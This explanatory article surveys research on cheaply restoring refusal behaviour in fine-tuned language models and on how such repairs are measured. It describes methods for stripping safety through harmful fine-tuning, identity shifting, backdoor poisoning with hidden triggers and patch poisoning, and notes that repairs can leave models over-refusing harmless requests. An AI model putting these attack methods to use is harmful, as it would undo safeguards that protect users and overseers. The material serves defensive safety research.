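# How to check that cheaply restored safety is robust and that the new skill is retained

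## What is cheap safety restoration, and what has to be checked afterwards?

Safety restoration is a change that developers make to a language model to bring back its refusal of harmful requests after fine-tuning has weakened it. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it a task such as writing database queries or summarising chats. Several research groups report that restoration is cheap, meaning that a handful of example refusals or a small edit to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is enough to make the model decline harmful requests again while keeping its new skill. The refusals and the skill have to be checked separately, because a test of one is very little evidence about the other.

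### How models come to refuse, and why fine-tuning undoes it

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing, some of it harmful. Developers then teach it to refuse harmful requests, usually in two steps. First, they train the model on demonstrations, including harmful requests followed by a polite refusal. Then they use comparisons between a preferred and a rejected answer to train the model to favour the preferred kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), both use such comparisons.

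Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve a model's safety. It raises the probability of the answers in the new dataset, and a set of database exercises contains no refusals. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the training objective rewards compliance with the task rather than the preservation of safety.

The classic demonstration that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned two models for a single pass on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, and gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share scored 5, the most harmful, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for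 Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%. They suggested that harmless data may weaken safety because the model forgets its earlier safety training, or because the pull towards helpfulness works against harmlessness.

The same effect appears in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests that it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. These runs updated every weight. LoRA, a common method that reduces the compute needed, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. With LoRA, Llama answered 2.4% of harmful requests after training on the same 100 examples, and 44.8% after training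 on 5,000. The harm therefore depends on the fine-tuning method as well as the data, and a repair that works after gentle fine-tuning has not been shown to work after more damaging fine-tuning.

### Three models and one number

Any claim of restoration involves three versions of a model: the original before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model, and the repaired model. Comparing the original with the fine-tuned model shows how much safety was lost and how much skill was gained. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the repaired one shows how the repair changed both. The comparison between the original and the repaired model is easy to leave out, but it shows whether safety has returned to its original level or has only improved since fine-tuning.

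The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, or ASR. Guo and colleagues define it in the standard way, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(M)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge labels } M(x) \text{ unsafe}\big]$$

Here *H* is a fixed list of harmful requests, |*H*| is its length, and *M*(*x*) is model *M*'s answer to request *x*. The bracket equals 1 when the judge, normally another language model, labels the answer unsafe, and 0 otherwise. If the judge flags 33 answers out of 330, the ASR is 10%. A lower ASR is safer. The word "attack" is a little misleading, since many of these requests are plain questions with no trick in them. Some papers instead report a safety rate, which is 100% minus the ASR.

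ASR depends on both the list of requests and the judge, so changing either can change the number while the model stays the same. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a Llama 2 model that others had fine-tuned on medical text. Its ASR was 0% on 100 general harmful requests but 28.8% on harmful medical requests. Anyone who had used only the general list would have concluded that the model needed no repair.

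An example shows why the original, fine-tuned and repaired models should all be compared. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repair models with a single safety example. Their Mistral 7B model had an ASR of 23.6% before they fine-tuned it, 34.5% after they trained it on database queries, and 17.0% after the repair. The repair roughly halved the fine-tuned model's ASR and brought it below the original's, but the repaired model still answers about one harmful request in six. Restoring safety to the original's level may not be enough, because the original may not have been very safe.

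### How the repairs work

Safety restoration repairs a model after fine-tuning has damaged its safety. Hardening defences instead train the model before release so that later harmful fine-tuning fails, and other methods alter the fine-tuning run itself. *Antibody* (2026) points out that these other defences may work only under certain training settings, while a later repair gives a company more control over the fine-tuned models it releases.

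The most direct repair is to train the fine-tuned model briefly on harmful requests paired with refusals. Guo and colleagues found that ten such examples were enough to undo the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones, and 50 were enough after 5,000.

Other repairs work on the weights directly. Safe LoRA filters the weight change, which is the difference between the fine-tuned and the original weights. It projects this change onto directions derived by comparing an aligned model with an unaligned one, as *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes. Antidote prunes the parameters that matter most for harmful behaviour, according to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026). In RESTA, the developer trains a deliberately unsafe copy of the original model, subtracts the copy's weights from the original's, and adds the difference, a "safety vector", to the fine-tuned model. *LSSF*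 (2026) first reduces such a vector to its main components, to limit its effect on the task.

A more local approach copies back only selected layers or neurons from the original model, in the hope that refusal depends on a small part of the network and the new skill mostly on the rest. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) gives some support for being selective. It copied weights from a safety-trained model into its base model, which had no safety training. This is a simpler case than repairing a fine-tuned model. A block of middle layers worked better than any other block, and adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusal.

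The last family leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes at inference, while the model is producing an answer. One method steers the model's internal activations towards refusal. This approach suits people who use a third party's specialised model and cannot retrain or edit it. The families overlap. For example, *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) retrains just two layers with 100 safety examples, then applies the repair only to prompts that look malicious.

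### What "cheap" means

How cheap a repair is depends on how many safety examples it needs, how much computing time it takes, and what other data or models it requires. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The most useful comparison of repair times comes from *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested several methods on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Brief retraining on one example took about 15 seconds per fine-tuned model. Adding the RESTA vector took under 7 seconds, Safe LoRA's projection took about two minutes, and EnchTable, which also adds a safety vector, took about seven minutes. The paper's own method, also called TRACE, took 0.41 seconds, but its patch had to be trained in advance, which took about 21 minutes and used 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless examples. TRACE therefore suits a company with thousands of customers better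 than someone with one model to fix.

*Q-realign* (2026) repairs a model's safety during quantisation, the routine step of storing weights at lower precision so that a model runs on smaller machines. It repairs a 7-billion-parameter model within 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The method of Chhabra and colleagues involves no training. It finds the direction in the original model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and writes that direction into the fine-tuned weights. It needs the original model, sets of harmful and harmless prompts, and some tuning of its settings for each model, but no safety data from the medical, legal or financial field in question.

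None of these figures includes testing whether the repair worked. When a repair takes less than a second, the testing is likely to take longer than the repair itself.

### Two claims, four outcomes

A "no trade-off" result means that the model is safe again and has kept the skill. Researchers test safety with harmful requests and the skill with the task itself, and neither score can replace the other. For example, a model that refuses every message has an ASR of 0% but has lost the skill, while a model left unrepaired keeps the skill but is still unsafe. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) also separates how a method recovers safety from what side effects it has when classifying earlier work.

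Real repairs fall into all four boxes. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems with harmful examples mixed in. Before any repair, 12% of the model's answers to harmful requests were safe, and it solved 40% of the maths problems.

| Safe again? | Skill kept? | What the tutor's users would find | Measured case from Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It does the maths and declines harmful requests | TRACE: 100% safe, 40% of problems solved |
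| Yes | No | It declines harmful requests and can no longer do the maths | SafeDelta, a projection method: 98% safe, 2% solved |
| No | Yes | It does the maths and still helps with harmful requests | One-example retraining: 33% safe, 40% solved |
| No | No | It is unsafe and useless | A TRACE patch trained without ordinary task examples: 5% safe, 25% on a general-knowledge test, against 68% with no patch |

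The bottom row comes from a different experiment, in which the patch damaged the model so badly that it repeated the same few tokens over and over. The 5% safety rate may be due more to the judge mis-scoring gibberish than to any real danger, but the model is unusable either way.

In the top row, "skill kept" means only that the repaired model's 40% equals the fine-tuned model's score. Without the original model's score, a reader cannot tell whether fine-tuning had improved the model's maths or made it worse. On a Qwen model with the same kind of training data, SafeDelta *raised* maths accuracy from 59% to 78%. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had damaged an ability which the repair then partly restored.

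Many weight edits have a strength setting, and increasing it tends to move a model from the third row towards the second. When Li and colleagues increased the strength of RESTA, the safety rate of a maliciously fine-tuned model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%. The same increase cut the accuracy of a harmlessly fine-tuned summarising model from 50.4% to 6.3%. A provider that must pick one setting for all its customers therefore has to trade safety in some models against accuracy in others.

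Other groups have found the same failures. In the *SLDR* experiments of Zhang and colleagues, on a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, Antidote's pruning cut unsafe answers from 11.5% to 1.5% on average, but task accuracy dropped from 92.4% to 84.9%. Their own method kept accuracy at 92.3% because it sends prompts that do not look malicious to the unrepaired model, so the skill is retained as long as prompts are sorted correctly. More retraining does not guarantee success either. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made models unsafe and then tried to realign them. DPO generally restored safety best, but it noticeably reduced the general ability of Llama 3.1. Several of the realignment methods left Gemma 2, which had resisted most attempts to make it unsafe, *less* safe than before.

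### Why the answer matters

Companies that sell fine-tuning train a model on each customer's data and then serve the finished model. Repeating the full safety training for every customer would cost far too much, so Li and colleagues argue that these companies need a light repair that does not destroy the skill the customer paid for. If the repair fails to restore safety, the company may release a model that helps with harmful requests while believing that it has fixed the problem. If the repair damages the new skill, customers have a reason to avoid it. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* reports that there is not yet a reliable way to certify that a safety-trained model remains safe after local fine-tuning, and recommends running the same safety, privacy, jailbreak and task tests after every update.

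The answer also matters to researchers, because some of them, including Guo and colleagues, interpret easy repair as a sign that fine-tuning hid the model's safety rather than erased it.

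## What did the studies that report no trade-off measure?

*Safety at One Shot*, by Zhang and colleagues, makes the strongest claim that safety can be restored without a trade-off. It reports that a single safety example fully restores a model's refusals and leaves its new skill intact, however many harmful examples the model has learned from. Zhang and colleagues mainly measured how often the repaired model answers harmful requests from a fixed list and how well it still performs the task. The results are excellent for the Llama models, but Mistral and Qwen still answer a noticeable share of harmful requests after the repair. Two other groups that tried the same repair found it much less effective.

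### Choosing the one example

Zhang and colleagues began with a pool of 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, most of them from an older collection of attempts to provoke models into bad behaviour. They used the original Llama-2-7B-Chat to write a refusal to each request. None of these requests appears in their later tests.

To pick the best example from the pool, they set up a two-level optimisation. The inner level trains the fine-tuned model on a selection of examples. The outer level scores the repaired model that results, and the selection with the best score wins. In slightly simplified notation, the outer level is

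$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{harm}}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(w)}(\cdot|x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{task}}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(w)}(\cdot|x)\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

and the inner level is

$$\theta(w)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}-w_i\log \pi_\theta(y_i|x_i),\qquad \text{starting from }\theta^*.$$

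The weights are *θ*₀ in the original model, *θ*\* in the fine-tuned model and *θ*(*w*) in the repaired model. The symbol *π* stands for the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers to a prompt *x*. The list *w* has one entry for each candidate example, which is 1 if the repair uses that example and 0 if it does not.

*D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term covers harmful prompts and is small when the repaired model responds to them as the original model did. The second term covers prompts from the task and is small when the repaired model responds to them as the fine-tuned model did. Together, the terms favour an example that restores the old behaviour on harmful requests and keeps the new behaviour on the task.

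The last term, weighted by *λ*, penalises large selections. The penalty is the same for every choice when exactly one entry of *w* is 1, so it matters only during the computation, when the entries can be fractions.

The inner level only raises the probability of the chosen refusal *y*ᵢ to the harmful request *x*ᵢ. It contains no task examples, so only the choice of example and the small amount of training can protect the skill. The outer level compares the models only on harmful prompts and task prompts, so it can miss damage elsewhere. If one candidate made a database model refuse harmless questions about computer security, the candidate's score would be no worse unless the task data included such questions.

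The winning example is a general question about getting around security checks, with a two-sentence refusal. Zhang and colleagues used it for all their main experiments, training for ten passes at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. With only one example in the dataset, this meant ten small updates to the weights. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the repair added 0.02 GPU-hours, or a little over a minute. They also repaired OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many.

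### Why one example might be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain the result through the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on an example moves the weights. For each weight matrix in the model, they broke the gradient of a safety example into separate component directions, ordered by size, using singular value decomposition. They then measured how much of the gradient the largest *k* components account for:

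$$\mathrm{CER}(k)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i^2}$$

Here *σ*ᵢ is the size of component *i*, *r* is the number of components, and CER stands for cumulative energy ratio. The 20 largest components account for 92% of the gradient in Llama-3.1-8B and for 86% to 95% in the other open models. Such a gradient is "low-rank", meaning that a few directions make up most of it.

Different safety examples also push the weights in similar directions. The main directions from a single general example overlap with those from the whole safety pool by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. If one refusal moves the weights in nearly the same way as 256 refusals, one may be enough. As a further check, Zhang and colleagues edited the weights directly along the leading safety directions, and twenty directions were enough to return safety to its earlier level.

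They also proved a result about speed. It assumes that the curvature of the training loss is concentrated in at most about *r* directions (here *r* measures curvature, not the number of components above) and that the loss has a regular enough shape. The number of training steps needed to bring the loss within *ε* of its minimum is then

$$t=O\!\left(\frac{r\,\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{G}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

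where *G* is the gap between the loss at the start of the repair and the lowest possible loss, and *ℓ* and *μ* describe how sharply the loss curves and how steadily it falls. The total number of weights does not appear, so a larger model need not take longer to repair. In their experiments, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all converged within ten passes. So did 7-billion-parameter models that had trained on 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. However, the theorem concerns the loss on the safety example itself. It gives the speed at which a model learns that one refusal, and it does not cover whether the model will then refuse other requests.

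The low-rank explanation is less well supported than the experimental results. Any short example tends to give a concentrated gradient, because the gradient of each weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token (a word or part of a word). Zhang and colleagues report the concentration of safety gradients only, so their results don't show whether an equally short, harmless example would look different. They also state that the main safety directions are nearly opposite to the harmful ones, but they report no measurement of that angle in their gradient analysis.

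*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It found that safety in five Llama and Qwen models is highly entangled with the components that serve learning in general, and has no separate directions of its own. If so, a low-rank safety update can still disturb the skill. The skill in *Safety at One Shot* may have survived simply because ten small updates changed little.

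### What the experiments tested

Zhang and colleagues tested five models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned models on three ordinary tasks, which were writing SQL queries, solving school maths problems and summarising chats. They did this for each task alone, and again with 100 harmful examples mixed in.

They measured safety in two ways. They measured attack success rate (ASR) on the 330 requests of HEx-PHI, a refusal benchmark, with a classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench, as the judge. They also scored harmfulness from 1 to 5 on the 520 requests of AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge.

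The task tests were 1,571 database questions, 1,319 maths problems and 819 chats to summarise. The maths score is the share of correct answers. The SQL and summary scores use ROUGE-1, which counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Word overlap is a loose measure for SQL, since a query can share nearly every word with the correct one and still return the wrong data. The tests of wider ability were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions, and MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions that GPT-4 marks out of ten.

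The published results cover the five models unevenly. They give MMLU and MT-Bench scores before and after repair only for Llama 2 and GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on SQL without harmful examples. They give harmfulness scores only for the same two models, though for Llama 2 these also cover training on 100 harmful examples. For Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen, they give only the ASR on HEx-PHI and the task score. The most striking repairs, which followed training on harmful data, therefore have no reported test of wider ability.

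### What the repair achieved

A mixed dataset tests a no-trade-off claim most clearly, because the model learns a useful skill and harmful behaviour at the same time. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for SQL data mixed with 100 harmful examples.

| Model | ASR: original | ASR: fine-tuned | ASR: repaired | SQL score: original | SQL score: fine-tuned | SQL score: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
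| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 96.7% | 0.0% | 26.4 | 97.3 | 97.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.2% | 17.0% | 12.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 99.4% | 10.3% | 78.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

Llama 3.1 answered nearly every harmful request before the repair and none of the 330 afterwards, although a test of that size can't show that the true rate is zero. Its SQL score, which had risen by about 71 points, fell by only 0.2. The maths and summary results were similar, and no repaired model lost more than 0.2 points on any of the three mixed datasets. Raising the number of harmful examples to 500 and then to 1,000 made almost no difference.

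Mistral and Qwen also kept their skills, but for them "fully restored" means that their ASRs after repair are well above zero and close to the original models'.

Zhang and colleagues found almost no side effects from the repair on the two models they tested more widely. SQL training raised Llama 2's ASR from 0.0% to 15.4%, and the repair returned it to 0.0%. Its SQL score stayed at 99.4, and its MMLU and MT-Bench scores barely changed. The repair brought GPT-4.1's ASR from 12.4% back to 0.0%, while its SQL score fell from 100.0 to 99.8. GPT-4.1 is a weak test of skill retention because it scored 97.5 before any fine-tuning, so it had little new skill to lose.

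One competing method, STAR-DSS, did almost as well on Llama 2. It adjusts the fine-tuning run itself, and it also reached an ASR of 0.0%, with an SQL score of 99.0. However, it added 2.45 GPU-hours, roughly 120 times as much as the one-example repair. In that comparison, the repair's main advantage was that it used less compute.

### How much depends on the example

A single example is not always enough to restore safety. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, which raised its ASR to 95.2%, and then tried repairing it with one refusal example at a time. A refusal about illegal activity reduced the ASR to 0.6%, and one about privacy reduced it to 1.2%. A refusal about hate or violence left it at 12.4%, one about personal financial advice at 15.2%, and one about malware at 16.4%. Three general refusals reduced it to 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3%. Across the 330 test requests, the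 worst example left 54 more harmful answers than the best.

The exact wording matters much less. Zhang and colleagues repeated the selection on 10,000 examples drawn from three public safety datasets, and each selected example brought the attack success rate of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 to 0.0%. The rate for both models stayed below 1% when the refusals came from other models.

In one of the winning examples, the user asks to hear "something bad" and the assistant answers only that it does not understand the question. The answer gives no reason for refusing and does not mention harm, yet training on this example brought both Llama models to 0.0%. This is consistent with the idea that the repair reactivates refusals the model had already learned, since the example contains almost no information about which requests are harmful. The model could also have become more likely to avoid answering in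 general, which would be less welcome.

As Zhang and colleagues added more examples, safety improved little further, while the SQL score dropped noticeably. Experiments by Li and colleagues, described below, suggest that one example can be too few.

### The attacks all came before the repair

Zhang and colleagues describe several of their tests as adversarial, but in each case the attacker acts first, by corrupting the data on which the model trains. The repair comes afterwards. These are tests of whether one example can undo different kinds of damage:

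- **Identity shifting** trains the model to present itself as an assistant that obeys every instruction.
- **Backdoor poisoning** trains it to behave safely unless a hidden trigger appears in the prompt.
- **Patch poisoning** puts the repair's own question into the harmful training data, with a harmful answer.
- **Paraphrasing** adds a safe-sounding opening or a misleading ending to harmful answers.

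The repair worked about equally well on all of them. Llama 3.1's ASR had risen to between 84.5% and 98.3% (for the backdoored model, with the trigger present) and returned to 0.0% every time. Mistral's ended between 15.5% and 22.8%, and Qwen's between 9.1% and 11.6%.

Two of these tests are more demanding than the others. Patch poisoning is a limited kind of adaptive attack, because the attacker knows which question the repair will use. The attack failed even though the model had learned a harmful answer to exactly that question. The backdoor test comes closest to an attack on the repaired model, because some test prompts contain the trigger. Llama's ASR on triggered prompts fell from 92.7% to 0.0% even though the repair example contained no trigger, which is good evidence that the repair generalizes beyond the exact form of its one example.

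Even so, a real attacker could also act after the repair. In the January 2026 text, Zhang and colleagues did not try jailbreaks on the repaired model, fine-tune it again, or test it on a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They list defences against adaptive attackers among the directions for future research. Their results support the claim that one example can undo the damage, as measured by ordinary harmful requests, but they don't show whether the repaired refusals withstand jailbreaks or further fine-tuning.

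### Why the repaired models score below the originals

Every repaired Mistral and Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues report has a lower ASR than the original. After training on 100 harmful examples and one safety example, the repaired Mistral answered 54 of the 330 requests (16.4%), while the original answered 78 (23.6%). Qwen's ASR fell from 12.1% to 10.0%. The selection objective is not designed to push ASR below the original's, since its first term is smallest when the repaired model behaves exactly like the original on harmful prompts.

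One explanation is that the repair improved safety. The original Mistral had incomplete safety training, and a little more may have helped the model recognise harmful requests it used to answer. The other is that the repaired model refuses more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. ASR cannot distinguish between these explanations because it counts only answers to harmful requests.

The repaired models' task scores held steady and Llama 2's MT-Bench score did not drop, which is some evidence that the models had not begun to refuse ordinary requests on a large scale. But database questions and school maths rarely sound dangerous, so a model could do well on those tasks and still refuse many innocent questions about medicines or computer security. Zhang and colleagues saw excessive refusal in the version of their method that edits weights directly when they made the correction too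 strong. Running the original and repaired models on the same harmless but suspicious-sounding requests would show which explanation is right.

### What happened when other groups tried it

Two groups compared their own methods with the one-example repair, and both got weaker results from the repair. Li and colleagues, who developed TRACE, tested the repair with a different list of harmful requests (StrongREJECT) and different judge models. The table gives the share of safe answers before and after the repair for three harmful training sets of different sizes.

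| Harmful training data | Llama-3.1-8B: fine-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B: repaired | Qwen3.5-9B: fine-tuned | Qwen3.5-9B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples (ShadowAlignment) | 18% | 100% | 3% | 36% |
| 500 examples (PureBad) | 10% | 67% | 5% | 53% |
| 1,000 examples (SafeRLHF) | 11% | 13% | 2% | 2% |

The first Llama result agrees with *Safety at One Shot*. The last row is hard to reconcile with that paper's claim that the repair works regardless of the number of harmful examples, because the paper reported an ASR of 0.0% for the same Llama model after training on 1,000 harmful examples. The number of examples may not be the cause, since the three datasets also differ in content. Longer harmful training made the repaired model less safe in at least one case. With the newer Qwen model and the 100-example dataset, its safety rate fell from 36% after five passes to 23% at the longer end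 of a range that went up to 30 passes.

*SLDR*, by a second group (Zhang and colleagues, not the *Safety at One Shot* team), found that the one-example method only partly restored safety and could reduce task accuracy. The group trained Llama 3.1 to classify film reviews, with between 0% and 20% harmful examples in the data. On average, the method cut the share of unsafe answers from 11.5% to 4.1% and reduced task accuracy from 92.4% to 90.6%. When the training data contained no harmful examples, the method raised the share of unsafe answers from 1.6% to 3.4%. On other tasks, accuracy at sorting news stories by topic fell from 83.0% to 76.0%, but the maths score rose from 72.1% to 75.3%.

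These comparisons deserve some caution because both groups were promoting a competing method, and researchers often spend less effort tuning a rival's method than their own. A repair of ten small updates is probably sensitive to its learning rate and to how much the earlier training changed the weights. But that sensitivity would itself matter to a company that cannot predict what its customers will upload.

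The same thing has happened to other methods. *Antidote* (Huang et al., 2025) reported that pruning harmful parameters reduces harmful answers while maintaining accuracy on the task. When *Safety at One Shot* tested Antidote on Llama 2, the ASR fell only from 15.4% to 10.8%, and the SQL score dropped from 99.4 to 92.5. A no-trade-off result from a method's own developers is therefore best read as showing what the method can do under settings that suit it.

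### Which checks the main papers ran

The newer methods did well in their developers' own tests. In every setting of Li and colleagues' main comparison, the model with a TRACE patch gave at least 94% safe answers and stayed within 1.7 points of the fine-tuned model's task score. They leave adaptive attacks and finer distinctions between safe and unsafe requests to future work. Zhang and colleagues used the *SLDR* method to reduce unsafe answers on the film-review task to an average of 0.08%.

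A repair from late 2025 went further in testing the model after the repair. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, make harmful text less probable instead of training the model on refusals. Their method solves

$$\max_{\theta} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\le L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_{\text{tuned}})+\epsilon$$

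where *L*<sub>forget</sub> is the model's loss on harmful examples and *L*<sub>retain</sub> is its loss on ordinary task examples. A higher loss means that the model gives the text a lower probability. The repair thus pushes the model away from harmful text as far as it can without raising the task loss by more than *ε*, which they set at 0.1. Unlike the inner step of *Safety at One Shot*, this one includes the task directly. In practice, they approximate the solution using the curvature of the loss, so that the update avoids directions to which the task is sensitive.

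Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and tested them on 382 AdvBench requests. After the repair, Llama 2 gave no harmful answers, while Llama 3.1 gave them to 3.0% of requests and Qwen 2.5 to 1.5%. A judge model labelled the answers, and people reviewed its labels. Bach and colleagues also tested the repaired models against prefilling and small changes to the weights, and report improved robustness to both. Their fine-tuning data was harmless, so the repair had milder damage to undo than the damage caused by the mixed datasets in *Safety at One Shot*.

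The table lists the checks in the four papers. Three papers made the test harder by making the earlier fine-tuning more damaging, while Bach and colleagues stress-tested the repaired model itself.

| Paper | Harmful requests | Judge | Tests of skill and ability | Harder conditions, and when they came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, *Safety at One Shot* | HEx-PHI (330) and AdvBench (520) | HarmBench classifier and GPT-4 | SQL, maths and chat summaries; MMLU and MT-Bench for two models | Before repair: up to 1,000 harmful examples; poisoned, backdoored and paraphrased training data |
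| Li and colleagues, *TRACE* | StrongREJECT | Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, with some manual checks | SQL, maths and chat summaries | Before repair: three harmful datasets and up to 30 training passes |
| Zhang and colleagues, *SLDR* | BeaverTails, DirectHarm4, HarmBench and HEx-PHI | Llama Guard 3 | Film reviews, news topics, maths, instruction-following and coding | Before repair: training data with up to 90% harmful examples |
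| Bach and colleagues, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration* | AdvBench (382) | Llama Guard 3 and human review | Loss on Dolly; tests of reasoning, maths, toxicity detection and truthfulness | After repair: prefilling and changes to the weights |

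## Do refusal benchmarks and automatic judges show that safety is back?

A refusal benchmark scored by an automatic judge is good evidence that a repair had a large effect, but much weaker evidence that safety has returned to its original level. In *Safety at One Shot*, Llama 3.1's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 96.7% to 0.0%, a drop that measurement error cannot plausibly explain. However, whether a repaired model is as safe as the original often depends on a difference of a few percentage points, which a different judge, random seed or sampling setting can produce.

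### What a refusal benchmark samples

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) describes refusal benchmarks as sets of harmful questions that a model can answer safely only by refusing. The paper uses SORRY-Bench, which has ten requests in each of 44 categories, from insults and fake news to terrorism and unqualified medical advice. Equal numbers per category give the benchmark breadth, but its ASR is an average over those categories and does not estimate how often real users would get harmful help.

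The usual benchmarks also leave out much of what people write to chatbots. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) points out that they typically contain 100 to 500 requests, most of them short, in English, similarly worded and limited to a single message. A model could refuse all of these and still answer a similar request in another language or late in a long conversation. The paper also warns about leakage, where a model trained on requests from a benchmark, or from a similar source, looks safer on that benchmark than it is elsewhere. A repair has this problem if its safety examples resemble the test requests.

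Finally, ASR counts all failures equally. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative, and the SORRY-Bench judge marked both answers as compliance. One was a harmless remark about the economy, which a separate toxicity scorer rated 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other was a string of abuse, which it rated 0.90.

### What no failures in 330 requests means

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each request with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the *p* that makes this chance equal to 5%:

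$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For the 330 requests of HEx-PHI, the benchmark in *Safety at One Shot*, this gives an upper limit of 0.9%. A repaired model with an ASR of 0.0% could still answer about one harmful request in 110. HEx-PHI has only 30 requests in each category, so a model that answers none of the malware requests, for example, could still have a true ASR of about 10% in that category. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure. These limits are optimistic because they assume that the benchmark is a random sample of the requests that matter.

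The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. The repaired Mistral in *Safety at One Shot* had a lower ASR than the original, but the 95% intervals for their true rates, roughly 13% to 21% and 19% to 29%, overlap slightly. Because both models faced the same requests, a test that counts only the requests on which they differed could show whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. That test requires the result for each request, not just the totals.

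Very small tests can show little except very large effects. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tested a hardening defence on ten prompts. With so few prompts, a refusal rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 76%. Two training runs with identical settings gave refusal rates of 20% and 40%, a difference of two answers. Beyer and colleagues accept that small tests are useful because they are cheap and can reveal a large effect.

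### How scoring methods disagree about the same answers

The simplest way to score answers is to search them for refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a typical rule, which counts an answer as harmful unless it contains one of 30 refusal phrases, is shorter than ten characters or begins with a block or error message from the provider. This rule takes almost no compute, even on 215,000 answers, but it can count an apology followed by harmful help as a refusal, and a polite change of subject as harmful. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026) audited keyword scoring and found that 27 of 31 refusals issued directly by the defence system contained none of the keywords.

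The alternatives to keyword lists assess an answer by its meaning. A text classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. A general language model can also assess answers if given written instructions on what counts as unsafe. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) says that classifiers are more robust than keyword lists, and that language models are easy to set up and perform impressively. Human review is slower, and people often disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

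Many repairs edit a model's weights, which can make keyword scoring less reliable. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared keyword matching with WildGuard, a safety classifier, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two methods agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.73 for the original models and 0.40 after weight edits that weakened refusal. When both methods scored the first 100 tokens, their average refusal rates across the edited models were nearly the same, but they differed by 7 points on a typical model, so a close average can hide errors that matter when checking a single model.

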